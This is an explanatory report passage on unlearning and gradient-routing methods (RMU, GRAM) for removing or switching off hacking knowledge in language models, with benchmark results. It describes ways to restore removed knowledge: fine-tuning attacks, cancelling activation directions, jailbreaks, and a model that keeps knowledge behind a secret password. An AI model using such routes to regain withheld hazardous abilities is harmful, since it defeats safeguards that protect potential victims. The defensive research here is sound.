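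## Can hacking knowledge be removed from a trained model?

A developer who has already trained a model without filtering its data, or who learns afterwards that the filter missed something, can try unlearning, which means changing the model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge. This takes far less computation than training a new model. Current methods can make a model fail questions about hacking, but most leave the knowledge easy to bring back.

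### Two sets of text

The developer collects two sets of text. The forget set contains text about the knowledge to remove, such as hacking guides, and the retain set represents what the model should keep. The developer then trains the model to do worse on the forget set while performing as well as before on the retain set.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model on the forget set with reversed steps like DETER's. It is unstable on its own because nothing limits how bad the model's predictions can get. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, reached about 10^71. A model that guessed at random among 50,000 tokens would score only 50,000. Gradient difference limits the damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set.

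*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a different method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which later studies often use for comparison. RMU targets the model's activations instead of its predictions. An activation is the long list of numbers that a layer produces for each token and passes to the next layer. RMU distorts the activations of one fairly early layer when the text is about hacking.

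The method compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. It also uses a random direction, *u*, which is a list of numbers as long as an activation, scaled to have length 1. Training tries to make this total loss as small as possible:

forget loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖² over the tokens *t* in the forget text

retain loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over the tokens *t* in the retain text

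total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

*h*(*t*) is the changing model's activation for a token, *h*₀(*t*) is the frozen copy's, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences. The forget loss pulls activations on hacking text towards one large, meaningless target, and *c* sets the target's size. The retain loss keeps activations on other text close to the frozen copy's, and *α* sets how strongly it does so.

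An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice. Li and colleagues found that the direction mattered little. The method worked because the activations became so large that later layers could not process them.

### One update

For Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues chose the seventh layer, with *c* = 6.5 and *α* = 1,200. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show an update. Suppose that *u* is (0.6, 0.8), so the target is (3.9, 5.2), and that a token in a hacking guide produces the activation (1, 2). The forget loss is

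(1 − 3.9)² + (2 − 5.2)² = 18.65.

The retain loss is zero because the model and its frozen copy are still identical, so only the forget loss affects the first update. The training algorithm works out how each adjustable weight affects the loss and changes that weight slightly. Suppose this moves the activation to (1.3, 2.3), which lowers the forget loss to 15.17.

The same weights also process ordinary text. Suppose a token in a Wikipedia article used to produce (2, 1) and now produces (2.05, 1.05). The retain loss is only 0.005, but multiplying it by 1,200 adds 6 to the total, which is now 21.17. The total has gone up, so the next update mostly pulls the Wikipedia activation back. Over a few hundred updates, training settles on weights that distort the activations for hacking text and barely change those for Wikipedia.

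RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, so any hacking knowledge stored in later layers remains. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

### What happened to the test scores

WMDP, the question set that O'Brien and colleagues later used for biology, has 1,987 questions on cybersecurity. Over 60% are about finding vulnerabilities and preparing attacks, which includes reading code and analyzing network traffic. Others cover well-known attack tools and how to keep control of a machine after breaking in. A model that guessed at random would get about 25% of the questions right.

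Li and colleagues tested three open models before and after RMU. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, including college computer science and computer security. All scores are percentages:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
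| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

This was a good result for 2024. The three other methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B left its cybersecurity score at 35% or higher and damaged its general knowledge more than RMU did. But RMU also lowered the models' scores in computer security, a subject defenders need, by 20 to 38 points. The overall MMLU score hardly shows this loss because it averages over many other subjects.

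The WMDP scores also suggest that RMU removed too much. In the sample described in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, 20 of 128 questions were harmless. Had Zephyr lost only the dangerous knowledge, it should have scored about 28% if it originally did no better on the harmless questions than on the rest, and about 37% if it could originally answer all the harmless ones. Its actual score after RMU was at the bottom of that range.

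A multiple-choice score is weak evidence of whether a model can hack. Li and colleagues warn that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into an attack. For security work, a low score can also mislead. One WMDP question asks what "grunts" are in Covenant, an attack tool. A model that gets this wrong could look up the answer if it has web search, and it might still find the missing length check in the hospital's program without knowing any attack tools. RMU trains a model to distort its processing of text that resembles hacking guides, so it may not affect how the model reads the hospital's program, which looks like ordinary code.

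Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions were a good stand-in for 122 more dangerous ones that they kept private. Zephyr's scores on the two sets were similar both before and after RMU, but all the private questions were about biology.

### Choosing what a security model should forget

To build their cybersecurity forget set, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for terms such as "fuzzing tutorial", "firewall bypass" and "network sniffing". They then had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for practical detail about attacks, and kept only those rated 9 or 10. The procedure is sensible, but defenders use fuzzing and network sniffing too. A tutorial that shows how to crash a program with malformed messages would help the hospital's engineer test a patch.

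A good retain set could train the model to keep neighbouring knowledge. Li and colleagues collected one on databases, operating systems and other areas of computing, but they used Wikipedia articles instead because RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text. Similar text helped the model relearn what it was supposed to lose. With Wikipedia as the retain set, almost nothing in training taught the model to keep its knowledge of secure programming, which may explain much of the drop in its computer security performance.

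A poorly chosen forget set can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with security. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested CTFTime, a set that other researchers had drawn from hacking contests. Using it with RMU on a Mistral model cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 50.2% to 4.5%, while using Li and colleagues' set cut it only to 48.2%. The MMLU score was 59.7% in both cases, so anyone who checked only that score would have missed the damage.

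Zhu and colleagues tried CTFTime with three unlearning methods on two models. In five of the six combinations, general ability fell by 14% to 38%. It also fell by 33% in one combination with Li and colleagues' set.

As a replacement, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write a textbook. The model divided the subject into 10 areas, listed topics in each for four levels of reader from elementary school to PhD, and wrote five short chapters on each of the resulting 800 topics. They used its 20,000 longest sentences as the forget set. In all six combinations, unlearning with this set removed some cybersecurity knowledge, and general ability never fell by more than 9%. They think the variety of the text helps.

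The generated textbook makes unlearning more predictable, but it doesn't solve the defender's problem. The developer supplies only the name of a subject, and a textbook on "cybersecurity" would presumably cover defence as well as attack. On the Mistral model, RMU with this textbook hardly changed the computer security score, but the other two methods cut it from 66% to 34% and 27%. A textbook on a narrower subject, such as turning a crash into control of a machine, would suit the patch writer better if the unlearning stayed within that subject.

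### Bringing the knowledge back

Li and colleagues tried several ways of recovering what RMU had removed. They trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from the model's activations, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automatic search for jailbreaks against Yi-34B. The search got past the original model's refusals in under 50 steps, but the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. This was encouraging, though they tried only two prompts. However, when they fine-tuned a similarly treated model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered.

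It is hard to tell from that recovery whether the model kept its hacking knowledge or learned it again, because the forget set itself teaches hacking. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed their retraining test to distinguish these cases by using facts that are independent of each other. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980. The tester applies unlearning to all the facts, fine-tunes the model on four fifths of them, and asks about the remaining fifth. If the model can then answer those questions, the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

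Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU, and training on random wrong answers. They mainly used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining: dates of historical events, MMLU questions, and 785 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. To make the WMDP questions independent, they removed near-duplicates and questions that tested skills.

They also gave the original model the same fine-tuning, to see how well it scored without unlearning. Every unlearned model recovered at least 88% of that score, provided the unlearning had not badly damaged its other knowledge. For example, if the original scored 60%, the unlearned model would score at least about 53%. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, since a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing. In this example, the unlearned model would have recovered at least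 about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing.

Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. In one experiment on historical dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but fine-tuning still brought back many of the dates.

### The birthday correction

A fourth set of facts gave a different result once an error in the data was fixed. Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to teach the model the birth years of invented people, then tried to make it forget them. In the first version of the paper, the models recovered these facts too. A reviewer's question about duplicate names then revealed that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When Deeb and Roger fixed this and reran the experiment, the models recovered less than 35% of the original score after gradient difference or training on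 wrong answers, so most of the information seemed to be gone. The recovery rate after RMU was still high.

The results for knowledge from pretraining did not change. In an update to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger concludes that testing unlearning on made-up facts added by fine-tuning is probably unreliable, though he has seen the problem in only one dataset. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be more superficial and so easier to remove. If a developer demonstrated unlearning by teaching a model invented passwords and then removing them, the hospital would learn little about whether the method could remove hacking knowledge from pretraining.

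Researchers also disagree about tests that retrain the model. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some of these tests teach the model substantial new information, which casts doubt on claims that unlearning is shallow. This is a fair criticism of fine-tuning on a forget set, but it applies less to Deeb and Roger's test, because they chose facts that should not help the model with one another. As a check, they took a model that had never seen the birthdays used in the test and fine-tuned it on some of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the others. They had no equally clean check for the cybersecurity questions, because the model had already seen that material in pretraining.

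Other attacks on RMU are harder to dismiss. Shankar and colleagues describe a study in which fine-tuning a model on just ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities, though those examples could hardly have taught it those abilities. Another attack in that study left the weights unchanged and cancelled certain directions in the model's internal signals. The model then scored 64.7% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

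### The 2026 survey's verdict

Shankar and colleagues add a level between suppression and removal called attenuation, in which the model's internal traces of the knowledge are weaker but recoverable. They call removal true forgetting, which requires the model to behave like one trained from scratch without the material. They conclude that most methods achieve suppression, a few approach attenuation, and none reliably achieves true forgetting. They also consider true forgetting the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, including attack techniques.

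The evidence supports their conclusion about existing methods, but the minimum they set is too strict for some uses. They say suppression is enough to stop a casual attacker who can only send prompts. Even true forgetting may not make a model safe, since a model can learn to find flaws from ordinary code.

Their advice on testing is more useful to the hospital. They compare current evaluations to a penetration test that checks whether a door is locked but never tries to pick the lock. A low WMDP score gives little assurance if an attacker can download the weights, so a buyer should ask which attacks the developer tried.

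### Unlearning as one layer

Unlearning is most useful when the developer runs the model on its own computers. A criminal who rents access, or who plants a comment in the hospital's code, can send text to the model but can't change its weights or internal signals, so most of the successful attacks above are unavailable to them. If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer can apply unlearning afterwards, just before putting the model into service, as Li and colleagues suggest. A jailbreak that gets past refusal training might then produce gibberish instead of an exploit.

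Unlearning also takes little enough compute that developers can repeat it. If a developer discovers that a filter missed a collection of exploits, it can run a few hundred updates instead of training a new model. Shankar and colleagues call this a corrective control because it deals with knowledge already in the model.

However, even an attacker who can only send text may be able to extract harmful information. Deeb and Roger cite research in which manually written jailbreaks did this to RMU models, although automated attacks had mostly failed. Developers would therefore still need classifiers and limits on what the model can access.

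Unlearning can also make a model less reliable at permitted work. Shankar and colleagues cite research showing that words from the forget set can degrade the model's response when they appear in a harmless question. This is a serious problem for the hospital's log analyst, which otherwise seems a good candidate for unlearning. The logs of a real attack are full of words that a hacking forget set contains, so the model might fail during an attack, when the hospital needs it. An attacker might also plant such words to confuse the model.

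### Methods that resist relearning

Some newer methods do much better on Deeb and Roger's test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why older ones fail. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the few dominant directions, and fine-tuning quickly changes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that fine-tuning reverses is roughly

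1 − exp(−*k* · *σ*² · *T*),

where *σ*² is the amount of variation along the direction, *T* is the number of fine-tuning steps, and *k* is a constant. Suppose that *k* · *σ*² · *T* is 3 for a dominant direction. Fine-tuning has then reversed about 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth as much variation, it has reversed only about 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore ignore the dominant directions when they calculate the forget loss, so that unlearning mostly affects the minor ones. They call this minor component unlearning (MCU) and combine it with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking makes the output of certain parts of the model as different from the original as possible, and CIR removes dominant directions from each weight update.

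They tested the methods on cybersecurity facts with a Llama model that originally scored 57.6% on them and 65.1% on MMLU:

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

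The last combination is a real advance, because retraining raised its score by less than six points and the model kept nearly all of its general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from CIR, since adding MCU alone lowered the score after retraining by only about four points. But the questions come from Deeb and Roger's filtered set, which leaves out skills, and RMU's results show that an MMLU average can hide a large loss in computer security. So we can't tell from this experiment whether the model could still find a flaw or write a patch.

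These results also come from one kind of attack, and a more persistent attacker might do better. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports fine-tuning attacks on several well-known unlearning methods, using biology questions. None of the methods stopped the knowledge from returning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates, which set how much each step changes the weights. Deeb and Roger had also searched more widely for settings that worked, and defeated a method designed to resist fine-tuning.

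*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes another method meant to resist relearning. For comparison, a model treated with an ordinary unlearning method went from 26% to 51% on biology questions after three passes through the retraining data. The researchers report that their method prevented this kind of recovery, but the test did not cover hacking.

Resistance to retraining also doesn't prove that knowledge is gone. The discussion under Roger's post describes a model that seems to have lost some knowledge but can still use it whenever a prompt contains a secret password. If the model also resisted fine-tuning, Deeb and Roger's test would not detect the knowledge, even though it was still in the weights.

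## Can one model hold hacking knowledge that is switched on only for trusted work?

Data filtering requires a separate model for each combination of permitted subjects, so a developer who wants to grant or withhold four subjects independently needs 16 models. It would be much cheaper to train one model on everything, keep each dangerous subject in its own part of the network, and switch that part on only for trusted users. Researchers have been developing this idea since 2024. In small models, the latest method is about as effective as filtering at limiting how well a model predicts text on a subject, but nobody appears to have tested whether it can switch off the ability to hack.

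### Choosing where knowledge goes

During ordinary training, any text can change any weight. After each prediction, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to improve the prediction. Knowledge from hacking guides therefore spreads through the network and mixes with other knowledge, which makes it hard to remove later.

Gradient routing restricts which weights a given text can change during training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) sets aside a region of the network for unwanted knowledge and labels some of the text that teaches that knowledge. The whole network still helps to predict the labelled text, but a mask blocks or weakens the resulting weight changes outside the region. After training, the developer deletes the region.

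The first test used a model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The unwanted stories, about 20% of the total, mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When every unwanted story was labeled, filtering held up best against retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

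Cloud and colleagues explain the advantage with an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories makes the region good at predicting text about forests. When an unlabelled forest story appears, the region already helps to predict it, so there is less error to correct and the rest of the network learns less from it. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations. The words most closely associated with that number then included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. Absorption would be useful for confining hacking knowledge, because any classifier will miss some of the text that teaches hacking.

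Their largest language model had 0.7 billion parameters, and they routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to one region of it. Deleting that region at first hurt the model's predictions more on ordinary web text than on virology text. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts, rose by 1.94 on web text and 1.69 on virology text. A short round of fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the damage. After some further training on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher than originally on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on web text. So the method had removed something specific to virology, though not very much, and training on two documents is only a weak attempt to recover it.

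### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) describes an improved version called selective gradient masking. The original method blocked gradients partway through the calculation, which distorted the updates to the rest of the network and still let some unwanted knowledge through. The new method calculates every gradient normally and then discards the ones for weights outside the region. It also switches the region off while the model trains on some of the text whose knowledge it should keep, so that the rest of the network learns to work without the region.

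The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared it with two filtered models. One was trained without the biology articles, and the other was also trained without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than both. The masked model needed about 5 or 6% more computation than an unfiltered model to learn general subjects equally well.

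Masking was also harder to reverse than RMU, the unlearning method that distorts activations. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology to match an unfiltered model, the same as the more strictly filtered model, while the RMU model needed 13 million.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge leaks out of the region when labels are missing. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then deleted the region meant to hold Spanish. Afterwards, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% had leaked. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. They also found that updates from unlabelled Spanish text would mostly affect the Spanish region, which is direct evidence of absorption.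 But Spanish is a convenient test because it looks so different from English, whereas an exploit and a harmless program can use the same language and most of the same commands.

### GRAM's core and modules

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) extends the idea to several subjects that a developer can switch on and off separately. AE Studio, an AI consultancy that also does safety research, developed it with Anthropic and published it in July 2026.

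Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's activation separately. GRAM keeps the ordinary MLP, which it calls the core, and adds a smaller MLP for each dual-use subject. These are the auxiliary modules. They all receive the same input, and the layer adds up their outputs:

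*h*_out = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*_in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*_in) + … + *m*_N*E*_N(*h*_in)

Here *h*_in is the activation entering the MLP, *E*₁ is the core, and *E*₂ to *E*_N are the auxiliary modules. Each *m* is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. The core is always on, so *m*₁ is 1.

Training works in batches, each of which is a set of texts that the algorithm uses for one update. The type of batch determines which parts are on and which parts change:

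| Batch | Parts that are on | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core; sometimes one random module as well | Every part that is on |
| Dual-use text | Core and the matching module | Always the module; sometimes the core |

*p*_cr (core robustness) is the probability that a general batch also switches on a random module, which teaches the model to handle general text whether or not a module is on. *p*_as (auxiliary spread) is the probability that a dual-use batch also changes the core and the other shared weights, including those for attention. If *p*_as is zero, only the module learns from dual-use text, and if it is one, the shared weights learn from all of it too.

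In their main experiment on real dual-use text, Roland and colleagues set *p*_as to 0.5, so about half of the dual-use batches also changed the shared weights. Some dual-use knowledge could therefore have ended up outside the modules. Anthropic's summary for general readers describes the shared weights as frozen whenever the model learns from dual-use text, which would be true if *p*_as were zero.

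### One batch of security text

Roland and colleagues illustrate the method with a sentence from the security domain. It defines an attack's success rate as the percentage of attempts that make a "victim" AI model misclassify something it would otherwise classify correctly. Suppose this sentence is in a training batch labelled as cybersecurity.

The core and the security module are on, and the modules for other subjects are off. Suppose that, for one token in one layer, the core's output is (1.0, 2.0) and the security module's is (0.4, −0.3). The layer adds them together:

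(1.0, 2.0) + (0.4, −0.3) = (1.4, 1.7)

Later layers turn this into a prediction of the next word. If the model gives "misclassify" a probability of only 10%, the algorithm calculates changes that would raise it. Those changes always apply to the security module. With *p*_as at 0.5, they have a 50% chance of also applying to the shared weights. The other modules don't change.

The security text would fill only about 58 of the more than 23,000 batches in the training run. Roland and colleagues sampled it at three times its share of the data, which makes about 174 batches. By this rough count, around 87 of them also changed the shared weights.

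After training, the developer chooses which modules to switch on. For the penetration tester, the developer leaves the security module on, and the layer produces (1.4, 1.7) as before. For the patch writer, the developer sets that module's *m* to zero, and the layer produces (1.0, 2.0). In Roland and colleagues' example, switching off a module mainly made specialised words such as "attack" and "misclassify" harder to predict, and hardly affected ordinary ones.

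This kind of switch has an advantage over training a model to refuse because the developer sets it outside the conversation. A planted comment in the hospital's code can't turn the module back on, however persuasive it is. The developer still has to decide correctly which users get the module.

### The compute ratio

The results depend on a measure called the compute ratio. Raw losses are hard to compare between subjects because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Roland and colleagues therefore express each loss as an amount of training.

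They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the text. They record its loss about 100 times as it learns and fit a curve to the results:

*L*(*s*) = *A* (*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*)

*L*(*s*) is the loss after *s* training steps, and *A*, *s*₀ and *α* are constants fitted separately for each subject. Inverting the curve gives the number of steps the baseline needs to reach a given loss. The compute ratio is the number of steps this gives for the tested model's loss, divided by the number it gives for the baseline's final loss.

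Suppose that for security text *A* is 10, *s*₀ is 0 and *α* is 0.1, and that the baseline trains for 20,000 steps. Its final loss is about 3.71. With the security module off, the GRAM model's loss is 3.90. The baseline reached that loss after

(10 / 3.90)^(1/0.1) ≈ 12,300 steps,

so the compute ratio is 12,300 / 20,000, or about 0.61. The GRAM model predicts security text as well as the baseline did 61% of the way through its training.

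The loss in this example is only 5% higher than the baseline's. Late in training, a model needs a lot of computation for a small improvement, so the 39% figure doesn't mean that 39% of the security knowledge is gone. A ratio of zero isn't realistic, since even a model that has never seen a security paper can predict much of the ordinary English in one. The most useful comparison is with a filtered model, which shows how well a model can do without the text.

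### Children's stories

The first experiment trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million computer-generated children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had their own module, and the core learned from the other 44.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering and with two methods that need less compute. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a filtered model and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on each withheld subject. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. The table shows average compute ratios, which should be high in the first two columns and low in the last two.

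| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM almost matched filtering in every column. LoRA seems to have removed more, but it was worse at general stories, so part of its low score may reflect a weaker model. Retraining restored nearly all of what MaxEnt had removed.

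A story shows the difference more clearly. The researchers gave the model an opening in which a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the model wrote that Samuel found a small glowing alien in his yard. With the module off, it could still continue the story, but it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields instead of aliens.

In these experiments, raising *p*_as from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for topics kept from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio for topics removed from 0.69 to 0.89. The shared weights became more useful, but the separation got worse. With *p*_cr at 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off and 0.87 with one on. With *p*_cr at 1, it relied on the modules and scored 0.79 without them. Roland and colleagues recommend values between these extremes.

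They also increased the number of modules from 4 to 20, and the model still kept the topics well separated. This matters for the hospital because one module for all of cybersecurity would be too broad. Switching it off for the patch writer could remove knowledge of secure programming along with knowledge of attacks. Separate modules for types of flaw and for writing exploits would suit the hospital's four security jobs better, if training could separate those subjects as cleanly as it separated topics like aliens and deadlines.

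### Four dual-use subjects

The second experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each auxiliary module was a tenth as wide as the core.

GRAM and LoRA removed the unwanted subjects about as well as filtering did, and their general performance stayed close to the baseline's. MaxEnt again failed once the researchers retrained the model. These results are averages over five versions, one with no dual-use subject and four with one each. GRAM's fivefold saving comes from producing all five versions in one training run, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each.

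LoRA offers the same saving, so the saving alone is no reason to prefer GRAM. But GRAM worked better when the model needed several subjects at once. With all four GRAM modules on, the model predicted virology text as well as with the virology module alone, whereas turning on all four LoRA adapters lowered performance in every category. One GRAM training run can therefore provide all 16 combinations of modules, while filtering would need 16 runs. A penetration tester who needs both security knowledge and an unusual programming language could have both modules.

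Roland and colleagues report in their blog post that GRAM also did slightly better than filtering on the subjects it kept. They suggest in their paper that learning about one dual-use subject helps with another. However, they also sampled the dual-use text at three or four times its share of the data, to compensate for a side effect of how they combined updates, and this may have helped too.

The retraining test used a fairly weak attack. For each removed subject, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, going over them up to 200 times. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered biology models with about 300 million tokens, 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues say their test represents an attacker with limited resources, and that even filtered models would partly recover under a stronger attack. The result therefore supports the claim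 that GRAM resists a small attack about as well as filtering does, but it doesn't show how well either would resist a criminal with a large collection of exploits.

### Half of the labels

GRAM showed its clearest advantage over filtering in an experiment on models with 400 million parameters, where half of the training text was unlabelled. With both LoRA and filtering, the shared weights learned from the unlabelled text as if it were general text. With GRAM, the researchers switched on every module for that text and trained all parts of the model on it.

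The results given earlier for that experiment are compute ratios on the removed subjects, where lower is better. GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. GRAM did slightly worse than filtering on general text (0.96 against 0.99). The researchers had to change the sizes of the core and the modules to get good results, so a developer could not reuse the main experiment's design unchanged.

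They attribute the advantage to absorption. In this explanation, the labelled security papers make the security module good at predicting security text, so unlabelled papers mostly change that module too. They have not tested this directly in GRAM.

The missing labels were also easier to handle than a real classifier's mistakes would be. Roland and colleagues removed labels regardless of the text's content, so the labelled half was a fair sample of the rest. A real classifier would label the obvious hacking guides and miss subtle material, such as a code change described only as "handle long names correctly". The California and virology experiments suggest absorption can extend to text that differs from the labelled examples, but it might not extend from a hacking guide to ordinary-looking code. If it did, the module could also absorb some of the programming knowledge the patch writer needs,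 and switching the module off would do more harm.

### Larger models

The third experiment tested seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with training text increasing from about 1 billion to 100 billion tokens. To save computation, the researchers compared only versions that kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew.

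This is encouraging, because a method that worked only in tiny models would be useless to a developer. But the compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, the bigger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack. Someone trying to break into the hospital could use whatever ability the model still has, however far it trails a version with everything switched on.

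Larger models also recovered less of the removed knowledge when the researchers retrained them on those subjects. Part of this was to be expected, because the retraining text stayed at half a million tokens while the original training text grew a hundredfold. An attacker targeting a larger model could collect more retraining text.

The researchers did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM did much better than expected on virology, the subject it had kept. They think this was because they changed how they combined updates at that size without also reducing how often they used the dual-use text. They plotted their guess at the correct value as a dotted line. The mistake doesn't undermine the general trend, but it shows how sensitive GRAM can be to details of the training procedure.

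### What the security module contained

The security text consisted of research papers, which often have little to do with breaking into a computer. The example about misclassification concerns fooling an AI model, which would not help anyone get into a hospital's records. The core was trained on ordinary code, which may be more useful than the papers for learning to find flaws.

The experiments also measured only how well the models predicted text. This usually correlates with ability at practical tasks, but a model could become worse at predicting the vocabulary of security papers and remain just as good at spotting a missing length check.

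The researchers also did not test later stages of training, when programming practice might rebuild some hacking skill in the core. If the model also practised hacking, the developer would have to route what it learned from that too. Cloud and colleagues tried something similar with a very simple agent that moved around a five-by-five grid. They used gradient routing to put the skills of reaching two kinds of square into separate modules, even though the trainers could only sometimes see which kind the agent had reached. Wanted and unwanted skills overlap far more in software repair.

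That overlap may limit any method of this kind. In a forum version of their post, Roland and colleagues ask whether entangled abilities make data filtering itself unworkable. If so, a method that imitates filtering has the same problem. Cloud and colleagues hope that gradient routing can offer a better trade-off, but they accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm another.

The forum post also raises the question of how GRAM differs from LoRA. GRAM did better at combining subjects and coping with missing labels, but only one experiment supports each advantage. In another test, on models with 100 million parameters, the results depended on whether the model learned the dual-use subjects during pretraining or afterwards. Using LoRA adapters instead of small MLPs for the extra weights made little difference. A developer with good labels might therefore prefer the simpler approach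 of training one filtered model and adding adapters later.

In the discussion under another copy of the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a reader questions whether GRAM will still be useful once models can keep learning and work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply is that it will, because a developer who runs the model can monitor what it reads, and because working something out takes a model more computation than remembering it. The second reason seems right, but the first is weaker in security work, where descriptions of attacks are routine.

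GRAM is not used in any Claude model, and Anthropic says "we're not sure it ever will be." Adding it to the training of a leading model would take a lot of work, and the developer would have to choose the subjects and settings before an expensive training run. If the security module turned out to contain the wrong knowledge, moving that knowledge would be harder than switching the module on or off.

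### Deleting modules before publishing a model

A switch works only while the developer controls the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can turn the modules back on. Roland and colleagues therefore suggest that developers delete the dual-use modules before publishing the weights.

AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the GRAM research as a promising way to make open models safer. It also reports that Judd Rosenblatt, who worked on GRAM, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the United States should build the world's most capable open model and remove its dangerous abilities before release.

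The newsletter says the protection held when attackers tried to train the knowledge back in. This is a generous summary of a test that used half a million tokens, and the company has an interest in promoting its own method. Deleting the modules also does not remove what the shared weights learned from dual-use text. A developer preparing a model for release could set *p*_as to zero, but in the story experiments this made the model worse at the topics it kept.

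A developer also can't take back a model it has published. If someone later finds an easy way to restore the knowledge, it will work on every downloaded copy, whereas a developer that runs its own model can withdraw it or add a new safeguard. The risk is greater for hacking than for virology, because hacking knowledge is probably easier to restore.

Still, deleting a module is better than publishing the whole model and relying on refusal training that anyone can remove. A developer could publish the model without its security module and host the complete version on its own servers for vetted customers. The hospital could then run the public version on its own machines to write patches, and rent the complete version for the week of its penetration test.

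## What does withholding hacking knowledge cost defenders, and does the model stay ignorant?

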